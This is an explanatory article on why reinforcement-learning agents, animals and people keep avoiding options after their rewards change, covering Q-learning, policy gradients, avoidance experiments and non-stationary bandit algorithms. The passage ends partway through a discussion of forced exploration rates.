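# When trained agents fail to notice that their rewards have changed

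## How a learned value goes out of date and stays that way

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Engineers have used it to train game players, robots, recommendation systems and language models. At each step the program, or agent, observes a *state* (the information it has about its surroundings), takes an *action*, and receives a *reward*, a single number that training pushes it to increase. The reward measures how good the chosen action was but gives no information about the other actions, so the agent isn't told which would have been best. Sutton and Barto (2018), in the field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, consider this the most important difference from other kinds of machine learning.

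An agent can remain unaware that a reward has changed. Suppose it has learned to avoid an option because the reward was low, and the reward later increases. The agent no longer chooses that option, so it gets no evidence of the increase and keeps its old estimate.

An agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions, usually a probability for each action in each state. Many agents also keep *value estimates*, which are learned predictions of the total reward that follows from a state or an action. The agent receives rewards directly from the environment, but it has to estimate values from experience, and it bases its actions on those estimates. A state that gives little reward can still have a high value if high-reward states regularly follow it. A value estimate is *stale* if it was right under an earlier reward and nothing has corrected it since.

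Rewards change for ordinary reasons, such as shifting priorities among the people a system serves, new regulations and revised safety constraints (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026, *Position*). A reward is *non-stationary* if its rule changes while the agent is learning. *Space-sampled Value Decay* (Störck, Hartmann and colleagues, 2026) uses the term more broadly, for problems in which the effects of actions may change too. *Continual reinforcement learning* is the study of agents that must keep learning because their world or goals keep changing.

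*Exploration* means trying actions that the agent does not currently rate best. In the simplest scheme, epsilon-greedy, the agent usually takes its top-rated action, but with a small probability (epsilon) it picks from all the actions at random. This is *forced exploration*, because the agent keeps trying every action at some minimum rate, however low its estimated value. If each action's reward never varied, one try of each would be enough. Sutton and Barto point out that when rewards can change over time, the agent has to keep exploring even if the rewards have no randomness.

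Methods also differ in whose actions they learn from. *On-policy* methods learn only from the current policy's own actions. For example, the developers of Cursor Tab, a code-completion tool that Behdin and colleagues discuss, collect users' reactions to the current model's suggestions, update the model, and then need fresh reactions. Each cycle takes one and a half to two hours. *Off-policy* methods can also learn from actions that some other rule selected, often through a *replay buffer*, a store of past experience that the agent keeps learning from. In principle, an off-policy agent can therefore learn about an action it avoids if something else takes that action. A replay buffer filled before the rewards changed doesn't help, because it contains the old rewards, and further training on them preserves the old value.

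### What one step of learning changes

Q-learning, which Chris Watkins introduced in 1989, is the standard off-policy method and the easiest place to see the problem. The agent keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ for each action $a$ in each state $s$. After taking $a$ in $s$, receiving reward $r$ and arriving in state $s'$, it makes this update:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

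The new evidence is the sum of the first two terms in the bracket, which are the reward just received and the best value the agent currently expects from the next state. The discount $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Subtracting the old estimate gives the error, and the learning rate $\alpha$ sets what fraction of the error the agent removes.

Each update changes only $Q(s,a)$, the entry for the action taken. A worked trace in *Learning to Act*, a chapter of *Artificial Intelligence: foundations of computational agents*, shows this. Its agent is healthy or sick and can relax or party, with all estimates starting at 0, a learning rate of 0.3 and a discount of 0.8. Relaxing while healthy earns a reward of 7, and doing so twice raises that entry to 2.1 and then to 4.07. The entry for partying, which earns a reward of 10, stays at 0 until the agent parties.

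Q-learning's estimates are guaranteed to converge on the true optimal values only if the agent keeps updating every action in every state, with suitable learning rates. Sutton and Barto call this continued updating a minimal requirement that any method must impose to find optimal behaviour in general. A well-trained agent that has stopped exploring no longer meets it.

### A safe action and a risky one

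Take an agent with a single state and two actions. The safe action always pays 1 and the risky action always pays −10. There is no future to plan for, so the $\gamma$ term drops out, and with a learning rate of 0.1 each try moves an estimate a tenth of the way toward the reward just received. Starting from 0, the risky action's estimate after $n$ tries is

$$Q_n = -10\,(1 - 0.9^n)$$

which gives −1 after one try, −1.9 after two and about −8.78 after 20. Suppose the agent makes those 20 tries early in training, while the safe action's estimate settles at 1. From then on it prefers the safe action, and rightly.

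Now the risky action's reward becomes +5. After $m$ further tries, its estimate is $5 - 13.78 \times 0.9^m$. The first try raises the estimate only to −7.41. After ten tries it is 0.19, still below the safe action's 1. The twelfth try raises it to 1.11, and the agent switches to the risky action.

The agent needs only twelve tries, but it takes the risky action only when it chooses at random. If it chooses at random between the two actions on 5% of steps, it takes the risky one on 2.5% of steps, or once in 40, so twelve tries take about 480 steps on average. If it chooses at random on 0.1% of steps, they take about 24,000. If it never chooses at random, it never tries the risky action again, and its estimate stays at −8.78.

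A different learning rule changes how many tries the agent needs, but not how long it waits for each one. If the agent kept a plain average of all the rewards it ever received from the risky action, it would need 56 tries instead of twelve, because the 20 bad results would always count as much as new ones. Sutton and Barto recommend a constant learning rate for changing problems because it makes the weight of an old reward shrink exponentially. But the weight shrinks only when the agent tries the action again, so a penalty from a million steps ago keeps its full weight if the agent hasn't tried the action since. Raising the learning rate to 0.5 would cut the tries needed to two, though estimates would fluctuate more wherever rewards are noisy. At 0.1% random choice, the agent would still wait about 2,000 steps for each try.

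Designers still have a good reason to reduce exploration. While the risky action gave a reward of −10, choosing at random 5% of the time reduced the agent's average reward by 0.275 per step, more than a quarter of the safe action's reward. At 0.1%, the reduction is only 0.0055. A designer who sees only the stable period will therefore lower the exploration rate, which is the right choice until the reward changes.

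In most tasks, the avoided action is also harder to reach. Suppose it lies beyond five junctions, and at each one the agent has learned to turn the other way, so that it turns toward the action only 2.5% of the time. The chance of making all five turns in one episode (a run from start to finish) is $0.025^5$, or about one in 100 million. The agent would therefore need about 100 million episodes on average to try the action once, and one try is not enough to change its preference. The agent still explores at random, but this exploration achieves nothing on any practical timescale.

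### Why overestimates get corrected and underestimates do not

In the reverse case, the agent's estimate for the risky action is still −8.78, but the safe action's reward falls from 1 to −20. The agent takes the safe action at every step, so it corrects that estimate each time. The estimate is −7.60 after five steps and −8.84 after six, which is below the risky action's, so the agent switches without needing any exploration. If the risky action's reward had meanwhile improved to +5, the agent would also discover that now, because the safe action's drop led it to try the risky action again.

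An agent that overestimates an action's value will take the action and learn the truth, but one that underestimates it will avoid the action and miss the evidence that would correct the estimate. In people and animals, this pattern is called the hot stove effect. *DisCor* (Kumar, Gupta and Levine, 2020) uses the term "corrective feedback" for the way overestimates get corrected. In a simple choice problem, an agent that picks what looks best gathers the data that expose its overestimates. Sutton and Barto describe how the opposite error can persist in agents that plan with a learned model of their environment. When the environment improves without disturbing the agent's usual route, the agent may not notice the error "for a long time, if ever".

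An underestimate does harm only when the underestimated action has become better than the one the agent prefers. If the risky action had improved from −10 to 0, the stale estimate of −8.78 would be badly wrong but harmless, because the safe action would still be the better choice. The agent's own records look the same whether or not the underestimate is harmful.

### Agents that adjust their policy directly

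Some agents do not choose by comparing value estimates. *Policy-gradient* methods, common in the training of language models, adjust the probabilities of actions directly. Typically each action has a score, or logit, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. For a single state, Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, give the expected change in the score of action $a$ as

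$$\Delta\theta(a) = \eta\,\pi(a)\,\left[r(a) - \bar r\right]$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $\pi(a)$ the action's current probability, $r(a)$ its reward and $\bar r$ the policy's average reward. The bracket is the action's *advantage*, how much better it does than the policy's average. With many states, the formula gains a further factor for how often the agent visits the state.

The factor $\pi(a)$ brings the old problem back, because it shrinks the updates for actions the agent rarely picks. After the change, the safe action gives a reward of 1 and the risky action gives 5. If the agent picks each half the time, the risky action's score rises by $1.0\,\eta$ per update. If it picks the risky action 0.1% of the time, the score rises by only about $0.004\,\eta$, which is 250 times less, even though the advantage is twice as large. With a step size of 0.1, the risky action needs about 1,300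 updates to go from a probability of 0.1% to one half, and about 1.25 million if it starts at one in a million. These figures describe average updates. A real agent samples its actions, so it goes for long stretches with no signal from the risky action and then gets a large update on the rare occasions it tries it.

Mei and colleagues prove that softmax policy gradient converges to the best policy, with an error that shrinks in proportion to $1/t$ after $t$ updates. But their proof uses the true gradient, which includes the reward of every action, tried or not, and a learning agent has no access to that. The error bound also grows with the inverse square of the lowest probability that the best action has during training. In one of their examples, three actions give rewards of 5, 4 and 4, and the policy almost never picks the best one. The gradient is then close to zero even though the policy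 gets nearly a full point less per step than it could, so training would appear to have finished to anyone watching only the size of the updates.

Reversing earlier training is slow even when the agent has perfect information about both actions. In *Beyond the Policy Gradient Theorem for Efficient Policy Updates in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2022) applied $n$ updates favouring one of two actions, then counted how many opposite updates it took to return to the starting policy. Policy gradient takes at least $n$, or roughly $3n$ if the learning rate decays with the square root of time, as designers often arrange to help training settle. Their alternative update takes a number that grows only logarithmically with $n$, but each update requires estimates for all the actions, including those the agent did not take.

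When values are stored in a table, the entry for an untried action does not change, but a neural network computes all its outputs from the same weights, so training in one state shifts behaviour in others. Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, studied game-playing agents that must descend a staircase to progress. "Descend" does nothing useful in the corridor before the staircase, so training lowers its probability there, and the shared weights also lower it at the staircase before the agent has ever arrived. They prove, for a simplified network, that the probability can fall exponentially. Rewards did not change in their experiments, but the same mechanism could plausibly strengthen or weaken an agent's avoidance of an action after the reason for it has gone, depending on what the agent is learning in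 other states.

### Three ways to miss a change

In the safe-and-risky example, the agent *never visits* what has changed. The remedy is to make it visit by adding more random choice, giving an exploration bonus for actions it hasn't tried in a long time, or using forgetting, which lets unused estimates drift back toward a neutral value.

An agent can also visit the changed place and *fail to carry the information to other states*. If someone sets the agent down beyond the last of the five junctions and lets it collect the +5 until its estimate there is right, its choice at the first junction still doesn't change. Q-learning as given above passes value back one step at a time, and only when the agent makes the move that leads into the revalued state. The estimate at the fifth junction has to change before the one at the fourth can, and so on back to the start, but the agent still avoids that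 route. Without a model of its surroundings, an agent can update only the states and actions it meets. With one, it can also make these updates in simulation by working backward from the state whose value has changed, as Sutton and Barto describe.

Kumar and colleagues show that this failure can occur even when no data is missing. They gave a Q-learning agent every possible transition in a small branching task with rewards only at the tips, and weighted its training by how often its policy visited each state. The tips got the least weight, so their values stayed wrong longest, and the agent kept using those wrong values to update the states above them. Repeated visits to a state could increase the error there. For one family of such tasks, they prove that the number of updates needed grows exponentially with the depth of the tree.

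Finally, an agent can see the new rewards where they matter but *no longer be able to learn from them*. The simplest cause is a learning rate that has decayed. At a rate of 0.001 instead of 0.1, the agent in the example would need 1,237 tries instead of twelve. At zero, it would never adapt. Behdin and colleagues complain that many developers train a policy and then freeze it before putting it to use, which has the same effect. Neural networks can also lose plasticity, the ability to fit new data, after long training on old data. Behdin and colleagues distinguish such weaknesses of the learner from changes in the problem itself. The distinction matters for the remedy because more exploration will not help an agent that is already getting the right data.

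All three failures look the same from outside, because the agent keeps doing what the old reward taught it. To tell them apart, an observer has to know whether the agent went to the place where the reward changed, whether its estimates or probabilities there changed after it went, and whether those in the states leading up to that place changed too. The cases that follow differ in which failure occurs.

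## Animals and people that go on avoiding a danger that has gone

In 1953 the psychologists Richard Solomon, Leon Kamin and Lyman Wynne published experiments on how to stop dogs from avoiding a shock that no longer came. They used a shuttle box, a cage divided in two by a barrier. A signal came on, and some seconds later the floor on the dog's side delivered an intense shock. A dog that jumped the barrier in time avoided the shock. Once the dogs were jumping reliably, the experimenters switched off the shock but kept giving the signal. The dogs went on jumping for hundreds of trials.

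A dog that kept jumping could not tell that the shock had been turned off, because each trial still consisted of a signal, a jump and no shock. It could learn of the change only by staying put. The experimenters therefore made nine dogs stay by blocking the jump with a sheet of glass. Even this did not stop every dog from jumping once the glass was removed, according to Vervliet and Indekeu (2015), in *Low-Cost Avoidance Behaviors are Resistant to Fear Extinction in Humans*.

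### Why the jumping was a puzzle

*Safety out of control*, a review of dopamine and defensive behaviour, describes how early learning theorists struggled to explain why animals learn avoidance at all, because they could not see how a non-event might reward an action. A successful jump produces no food and no relief from pain, only the absence of a shock, and shocks are absent nearly all the time. Some theorists had treated avoidance as a Pavlovian reflex, like a dog salivating at the sound of a metronome. *Avoidance learning*, a 2015 review of the theories, points out that jumping cancels the shock, whereas salivating has no effect on whether the food arrives.

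In 1947, O. H. Mowrer proposed a two-factor theory to explain what rewards an animal for avoiding a shock, when the only visible result is that no shock comes. The first factor is Pavlovian conditioning, in which the animal comes to fear the signal because shocks follow it. The second is learning by reward. Jumping takes the animal away from the signal, which reduces its fear, and this relief rewards the jump.

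The theory explains how avoidance begins but wrongly predicts how it ends. A signal should become less frightening each time no shock follows it, which is what happens whenever the animal jumps in time. As the fear fades, so should the relief that rewards jumping, and the animal should eventually stop. Solomon's dogs became a standard objection to the theory because they kept jumping.

### Fear fades but the habit stays

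Reinforcement learning has a close relative of two-factor theory in the *actor-critic* model, which splits the learner into two parts. *Absence of “Warm-Up” during Active Avoidance Learning in a Rat Model* describes them in the context of avoidance: the critic learns how good or bad each state is, and the actor learns which response to select, using the critic's predictions. Both parts learn from the same error,

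$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

where $V(s)$ is the critic's value for the state the animal was in and $V(s')$ its value for the state that followed. A positive error means that things turned out better than the critic predicted. The critic then raises its value for the first state, and the actor raises its score for the action just taken.

Suppose a shock gives a reward of −10, the safe compartment is worth 0, the actor and critic both learn at a rate of 0.1, and there is no discounting. After enough shocks, the critic values the signal at −10, which represents the dog's fear. When the dog first jumps, it receives no reward, but it moves from a state worth −10 to one worth 0, so the error is +10. The critic raises the signal's value to −9, and the actor adds 1 to its score for jumping. The next jump gives an error of +9, the one after that +8.1, and each later error is again 10% smaller.

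After 20 jumps the signal's value is about −1.2, so most of the fear has gone, but the score for jumping has risen by about 8.8. If the scores for jumping and staying started equal, the softmax rule gives staying a probability of about one in 6,500. Any shocks the dog took while staying would have made that probability even lower. Further jumps raise the score by smaller and smaller amounts but never lower it.

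Mowrer's two-factor theory requires a fresh drop in fear to reward each jump, but the model does not. In the model, the actor's score changes only when there is an error, and there is no error once the critic predicts zero and the jump delivers zero. Switching off the shock changes neither number. The model therefore predicts that the dog will show little fear but keep jumping for as long as the experiment continues.

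Even if this dog stayed by accident, it would learn very little. By now the critic's estimate for the signal is nearly zero, and a stay without a shock is also worth zero, so the error is tiny. Jumping carries no penalty in this version of the model, so the two actions are now equally good and the dog loses nothing by continuing to jump.

### Why rats stop in the end

Avoidance sometimes fades without help. *Computation in Psychotherapy, or How Computational Psychiatry Can Aid Learning-Based Psychological Therapies* (Moutoussis, Shahar and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which rodents received a shock about ten seconds after a light came on, at first with no way to escape. The experimenters then gave the animals a barrier to jump and switched off the shocks at the same time. Over the next 20 trials the animals jumped sooner and sooner, although there was no longer anything to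 avoid. They kept jumping early for many more trials before the avoidance faded. After 270 trials they were staying on the once-dangerous side past the time when the shock used to arrive.

A simulation from 2008, which Moutoussis and colleagues restate, reproduces the whole course. It divides the wait between light and shock into a chain of six states, with the shock at the sixth, and lets the simulated animal jump to safety before then. Early jumps keep the animal out of the later states, so those states keep their bad values. But the animal's timing is imperfect, and it sometimes jumps late, say from the third state, after nothing bad has happened there. The third state's value improves a little, the animal stays there more often, and the same then happens with the next state. The jumps come later and later until they stop.

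Two assumptions separate this case from that of the dog that jumps forever. The first is that each jump carries a small penalty, without which the animal would have little reason to prefer staying even after learning that it is safe. In the example above, a penalty of 0.5 per jump would settle the signal's value at −0.5 instead of 0. Staying without being shocked would then turn out 0.5 better than predicted, which would give the actor a reason to favour it. The second assumption is that the animal still jumps late occasionally, which amounts to accidental exploration. If it never did, it would keep taking the penalty for a pointless jump on every trial.

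Moutoussis and colleagues point out an awkward consequence for psychiatry. Patients with anxiety disorders also lapse now and then, but their avoidance does not seem to wear away as the rodents' did. Nor can avoidance alone explain how a false fear grows in the first place. Suppose a person gives probability $p$ to the idea that a situation is harmless, and suppose that if it were dangerous, it would still pass off without harm with probability $q$. After one visit without harm, Bayes' rule gives a new probability of

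$$\frac{p}{p + q(1-p)}$$

which is always larger than $p$, as long as $p$ is neither 0 nor 1 and $q$ is below 1. With $p = 0.1$ and $q = 0.5$, one uneventful visit raises the probability of harmlessness to 0.18. With $q = 0.9$, a danger that seldom strikes, it rises only to 0.11. Learning can be very slow, then, but it should not run backwards.

Anxious people may go on avoiding a harmless situation because they read each harmless outcome as a near miss. A woman afraid of being mocked in coffee shops goes to one with a friend, feels anxious, and concludes that she only just escaped humiliation, even though the visit gave her evidence that she was safe. If this explanation is right, no number of visits would be enough unless she interpreted them differently. It is still a hypothesis, which proposed brain-imaging experiments could test.

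### Bad luck does the same work as a changed reward

The dogs' estimate of the danger was once correct, but an estimate that was never correct can last just as long. Jerker Denrell and James March described this in 2001 as the *hot stove effect*, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, hot or cold. A person who doesn't return to a good restaurant after one bad meal never finds out that the meal was unusual. This is the asymmetry between underestimates and overestimates from the safe-and-risky example.

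The early theory assumed that people drop the disliked option completely, but often they only choose it less. An employer who prefers graduates of one university may still hire a few from another when the first can't supply enough. Denrell (2024) proves in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that the bias remains even when people only choose the option less.

In Denrell's worked example, an option's payoffs are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The learner tries the option twice, then ten more times if the average of those two results is positive, or once more if it isn't. The learner then estimates the option's value as the plain average of all the results. The expected estimate is −0.141, and about 59% of learners underestimate the true value.

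This happens because the effect of an unlucky start fades less than that of a lucky one, though both are equally common. Suppose the first two results average +1. If ten more results follow, with an expected total of 0, the expected average falls to 2/12, or about 0.17. If the first two results average −1 and only one more follows, also with an expected value of 0, the expected average is still −2/3.

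The proof covers any distribution of payoffs and any rule under which a better first average leads to a larger second sample, provided the learner always samples at least once more. It also covers learners who give recent results more weight, such as the agent with a constant learning rate in the earlier example. Ideal Bayesian reasoners have beliefs that are right on average. But when payoffs and prior beliefs are both normally distributed, most of these reasoners still end up too pessimistic, and a minority who are too optimistic balance them out.

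Enough further samples remove the bias, but they take a long time to collect when the rate of forced exploration is low. Until then, the learner tends to underestimate the value of whatever it samples least. The bias also grows with the noise, and with a standard deviation of 5 in the same example, the expected average is −0.705.

### A trap made by a rule that is half right

People usually sort things into kinds rather than judging each one on its own record, so one mistaken rule can keep them away from many good options. Li, Gureckis and Hayes (2021) studied this in *Can losses help attenuate learning traps?*, in which 215 adults in the United States played an online game about collecting honey from bees.

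The bees varied in four features, such as number of legs (two or six) and body pattern (spotted or striped), which made 16 kinds. Two of the features determined which bees were dangerous. In the version with frequent gains, the four kinds with a particular combination (six legs and stripes, say) were dangerous, and approaching one lost 3 points. Approaching any of the other 12 gained 1 point, and avoiding a bee left the score unchanged. Participants made 128 choices with feedback and then 32 without. A player might notice that some six-legged bees are dangerous and avoid them all. A player who does this earns 8 points for each round of 16 bees, compared with 12 under the full rule, and never approaches the four harmless six-legged kinds that would reveal the mistake.

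Some participants saw a bee's type only if they approached it. In the frequent-gains version, 39.1% of this group followed a one-feature rule in the final test. Other participants saw the type whether or not they approached, and this full feedback made the odds of using the correct rule instead of a one-feature rule about three times as high during learning and four times as high in the test. In an earlier experiment by Rich and Gureckis with the same payoffs, fewer than a quarter of the people who learned only from their own approaches found the full rule. *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It* attributes this kind of trap to selective attention, because people who have settled on one feature stop looking at the others.

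Li and colleagues also reversed the payoffs, so that approaching 12 kinds of bee lost 1 point and approaching the other four gained 3. Among people who saw only the results of their own approaches, the odds of using the correct rule instead of a one-feature rule in the test were about eight times as high as with the original payoffs. Li and colleagues' explanation is that losses make people pay closer attention. A simpler explanation is also possible. With the reversed payoffs, people using a one-feature rule mistakenly approach bad bees and see that they lose a point each time. With the original payoffs, they mistakenly avoid good bees and don't see the points they could have gained.

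Nothing in the game changed, so these players' belief was wrong from the start. The game is still relevant to the dogs, because players given full feedback saw what they had missed and did better under the same rewards. The missing evidence therefore explains a good part of the trap.

### Making the learner stay

If avoidance keeps a learner from discovering that a danger has gone, the direct remedy is to prevent the avoidance. Psychologists call this *response prevention*. The learner stays in the feared situation, cannot or does not escape as usual, and finds that no harm follows. In a recent mouse study, *A synaptic mechanism for encoding the learned value of action-derived safety*, experimenters confined each animal to one chamber behind a clear divider and gave it 15 warning signals without a shock. On later days they removed the divider and watched whether the mouse still fled. Human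 patients take part by agreement. Someone who fears contamination, for example, touches a dirty object and then doesn't wash. Moutoussis and colleagues note that response prevention is the first-line treatment in England for adults with obsessive-compulsive disorder.

In their simulation, the treatment sends the animal down the whole chain of states with the shock turned off. This only has to improve the states' values enough that the animal starts to linger when it is free to leave. Ordinary experience can then bring the values the rest of the way back to zero. Experiments with rats broadly agree. Vervliet and Indekeu summarise studies, using milder shocks than Solomon's, in which rats stopped avoiding sooner after response prevention than after unshocked trials with the escape left open, though not immediately.

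Vervliet and Indekeu then tested the remedy on people, in two experiments with 20 participants each. A lamp on a screen turned blue before an uncomfortable shock and yellow when no shock was coming. Clicking a red button cancelled the shock, and participants soon clicked mostly at the blue lamp. They then saw the blue lamp 8 or 12 times without shocks. The first experiment removed the button during these trials, while the second left it on the screen but told participants not to use it. Participants' ratings of danger rose sharply when they could no longer click, then fell over the following trials. When they could click again, they clicked less than before, but still far more at the blue lamp than at the yellow one. After four such trials, the experimenters stopped them from clicking again, and ratings of danger at the blue lamp rose above their level at the end of the earlier trials without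 clicking.

The participants had good reason to click, since clicking carried no penalty, nobody had told them that the shocks were over, and they were still slightly afraid when the button came back. The test was also too short to show whether the clicking would have died out. Still, the result fits the actor-critic account. When the learner can't escape, the critic learns that the situation is safe, but the actor doesn't lower its score for escaping because no escape takes place. People may also see what happens without the button as poor evidence of what will happen with it. Telling people not to click reduced later clicking more than removing the button did, perhaps because the scene changed less between treatment and test when the button stayed.

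### When avoiding costs something

Avoiding danger usually means giving something up. *A history of avoidance does not impact extinction learning in male rats* (López-Moraga, Luyten and Beckers, 2024) describes a task with this trade-off. Hungry rats pressed a lever for food. When a tone warned of a foot shock, a rat could step onto a safe platform, but it couldn't reach the lever from there. Each of these rats had a partner that had no platform and received exactly the same shocks, so the two differed only in whether they had been able to avoid shocks.

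The experimenters then stopped the shocks. In the first of three experiments, they also removed the platform. They expected the rats that had used it to lose their fear faster than their partners, because a sense of control was thought to help. In the second, they left the platform in place and expected those rats to learn more slowly, because they could keep hiding on it. Neither prediction was clearly confirmed. Fear fell in much the same way in both groups, and in the second experiment the rats used the platform significantly less after a single session, even though it was still available.

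López-Moraga and colleagues conclude that having to give something up in order to avoid a danger, as in real life, protects against the harm that avoidance is thought to cause. The simulation also gives a reason to expect this, since a hungry rat gains something each time it stays at the lever through a tone. But avoidance meant giving something up in all three experiments, so the evidence that this matters comes from comparison with other studies, which also differed in other ways. The groups were also small, so the experiments could have missed a modest effect of past avoidance.

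Giving animals a reason to stop avoiding a past danger doesn't always work, either. *Persistent active avoidance correlates with activity in prelimbic cortex and ventral striatum* reports a similar platform task in which the experimenters removed the platform and repeated the tone without shocks until each rat had largely stopped reacting to it. That took three sessions for 45% of the rats and four or five for the rest. Vervliet and Indekeu recount that a significant amount of avoidance returned when the platform was put back the next day, even though stepping onto it still meant giving up food.

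Ball and Gunaydin (2022), in *Measuring maladaptive avoidance*, suggest that persistent avoidance can have different causes. If the animal was free to avoid throughout, it may have had too few chances to learn that the danger was over. If it had those chances and is no longer afraid, the avoidance may have become a habit that the cue triggers whatever the outcome. Longer training seems to make avoidance more persistent. In *Prolonged avoidance training exacerbates OCD-like behaviors in a rodent model*, rats trained on the platform for 8 or 20 days then heard the tone without shocks for four days while a barrier blocked the platform. The two groups froze equally at first, but the rats with 20 days of training still froze significantly more on the fourth day, and they went on avoiding afterwards.

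## An abandoned option that improves: slot machines and a maze

In the *multi-armed bandit* problem, named after an old nickname for slot machines, a player faces several options with unknown payoffs. In each round the player picks one option and sees only that option's reward. The safe-and-risky example is a bandit with two options, but in most bandit problems the payoffs are noisy, so a single try gives little information. Statisticians first used bandits to model clinical trials, in which the options are treatments of unknown effect, as Besson, Kaufmann and colleagues recount in *Efficient Change-Point Detection for Tackling Piecewise-Stationary Bandits* (2019).

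An algorithm's *regret* is the reward it can expect to lose compared with always playing the best option. If a poor option's average reward is 0.5 lower than the best one's, each try adds 0.5 to the regret. An algorithm keeps its regret low by rarely trying poor options, though it has to try them sometimes to find out that they are poor.

A standard method is the *upper confidence bound* algorithm, or UCB. In round $t$ it plays the option with the highest score

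$$\bar X_i + B\sqrt{\frac{\xi \log t}{N_i}}$$

where $\bar X_i$ is the option's average reward so far, $N_i$ the number of times the algorithm has tried it, $B$ the largest possible reward and $\xi$ a constant. The second term is an exploration bonus, which is large for options with few tries. Because $\log t$ keeps growing, UCB eventually returns to every option, but it waits longer each time. Its regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, which is the best possible rate when payoffs never change.

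In the *switching* version of the problem, payoffs stay the same for a while and then change abruptly at moments the player doesn't know, called breakpoints. Regret is now the gap between the algorithm's payoff and that of a player who always knows which option is currently best. A news site has this problem when its readers want politics during an election debate and basketball during the playoffs.

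### Doing well in a stable world delays discovery

Garivier and Moulines (2011), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Switching Bandit Problems*, proved a limit that applies to every algorithm. Suppose an algorithm has regret $R$ over $T$ rounds of a problem in which nothing changes. Then there is a changed version of that problem, with only two breakpoints, in which its regret is at least

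$$C\,\frac{T}{R}$$

The constant $C$ depends on how poor the changed option was, how much better it becomes than the old best one, and how easy it is to tell its new payoffs from its old ones in a single try. The theorem assumes that the algorithm tries the poor option at least a few times, but not in a large share of rounds.

The proof starts with a poor option that the algorithm tries $N$ times on average when nothing changes. It then divides the $T$ rounds into windows of equal length and makes the poor option the best one during a single window, after which it returns to normal. Until the algorithm tries the option in that window, it receives the same rewards as it would have without the change, so it behaves the same. Even after a few tries, noise in the rewards may still hide the difference.

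When $N$ is smaller, a window can be longer and still contain too few tries to reveal the change. The proof uses windows of roughly $T/N$ rounds, adjusted for how much each try reveals. In an average window, the algorithm misses much of the improvement, and its loss is proportional to $T/N$. Each of the $N$ tries added to the regret $R$ in the stable version, so $N$ must be low if $R$ is low. The loss is therefore at least proportional to $T/R$.

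Therefore, no algorithm can keep its regret well below $\sqrt{T}$ in both stable and changed problems. Because UCB's regret is logarithmic in stable problems, it must be at least on the order of $T/\log T$ in some changed problem, which is almost as bad as never adapting.

Suppose that over a million rounds the best option pays 0.6 on average and the poor one 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1. A bound from Garivier and Moulines limits UCB to about 110 tries of the poor option. Trying it at a fixed rate of $\sqrt{\log T/T}$, or 0.37% of rounds, would mean about 3,700 tries.

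| Over a million rounds | Logarithmic sampling | Fixed rate of $\sqrt{\log T/T}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Tries of the poor option | about 110 | about 3,700 |
| Tries in the second half | 5 or 6 | about 1,860 |
| Rounds between tries at the halfway point | about 62,500 | about 270 |
| Reward lost on these tries if nothing changes | about 55 | about 1,860 |

Suppose the poor option rises to 0.9 at the halfway point, just after UCB has tried it. UCB then goes some 60,000 rounds without trying it again, losing 0.3 per round, or nearly 19,000 in total. Nearly all the delay comes before that next try, because UCB recovers quickly afterward. If payoffs are steady, one good result raises the option's average by more than the extra try lowers its bonus, so UCB tries the option again at once.

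Huang, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2025) show the same trade-off in *Detection Augmented Bandit Procedures for Piecewise Stationary MABs*. They compared UCB with klUCB, a refinement that tries poor options less often and does better when payoffs are stable. In simulations with five options over 100,000 rounds, where payoffs changed about every 1,000 rounds on average, UCB's regret was about 12,600 and klUCB's about 14,600. UCB also did better at the other five rates of change they tested. Huang and colleagues attribute this to UCB trying poor options more often.

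The theorem guarantees only that some improvement will go unseen for a long time. In a simulation by Garivier and Moulines, three options paid out with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4. The third rose to 0.9 at round 3,000 and fell back to 0.4 at round 5,000. UCB detected the rise very quickly, because the third option had been only slightly worse than the best and UCB's estimate of it was still uncertain. It reacted much more slowly to the fall, even though it was playing the third option and getting poor results, because it keeps a plain average of each option's results. After 2,000 plays at 0.9, it takes 8,000 plays at 0.4 to bring the average down to the first option's 0.5. The exploration bonus shortens the wait somewhat, but the experiment had only 5,000 rounds left.

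### Forgetting by the clock

Garivier and Moulines analysed two versions of UCB that drop old results or give them less weight. Sliding-window UCB uses only the results of the last $\tau$ rounds. Discounted UCB, which Kocsis and Szepesvári had proposed in 2006, multiplies the weight of every old result by a number slightly below 1 in each round.

Both methods reduce the weight of an old penalty as time passes, whatever the player does, whereas the earlier Q-learning agent, with its constant learning rate, reduces it only when it tries the action again. If UCB goes long enough without choosing an option, the old results drop out of the window, $N_i$ shrinks and the bonus grows until the algorithm has to try the option again. Forgetting therefore makes the algorithm explore, as well as helping its averages adapt faster.

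In the simulation, both versions adapted to the two breakpoints much faster than UCB did. Their performance is also within logarithmic factors of the theoretical limit. But their designer has to choose the window or the discount in advance, and the best choice depends on how many changes will occur. For a million rounds and two breakpoints, the recommended window is about 5,300 rounds. A designer who expects no changes should use a window as long as the whole experiment, which makes the algorithm the same as ordinary UCB.

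### Testing for changes

Other algorithms keep all their results until they find evidence of a change, and then start again. They combine a bandit algorithm with a *change detector*, a statistical test that runs on each option's rewards. One of the simplest detectors, which Besson and colleagues describe, splits an option's most recent results into an older and a newer half and signals a change if the two averages differ by more than a set threshold. More elaborate detectors try every split point and test whether two averages explain the results much better than one.

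A detector can't find a change in an option that nobody plays, so designers add forced exploration. Huang and colleagues' method plays every option once in turn at regular intervals and uses the ordinary bandit algorithm in the remaining rounds. Ding, Hsieh and Sharpnack (2020), in *Multiscale Non-stationary Stochastic Bandits*, select the exploration rounds at random in advance, giving each option a share of $\sqrt{\log T/T}$.

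That rate balances two costs. Suppose that each forced try costs 1, that each round of missing a change also costs 1, and that a detector needs about $\log T$ tries to be confident of a change. If the algorithm tries the option in a fraction $\alpha$ of rounds, and one change occurs, the total cost is

$$\alpha T + \frac{\log T}{\alpha}$$

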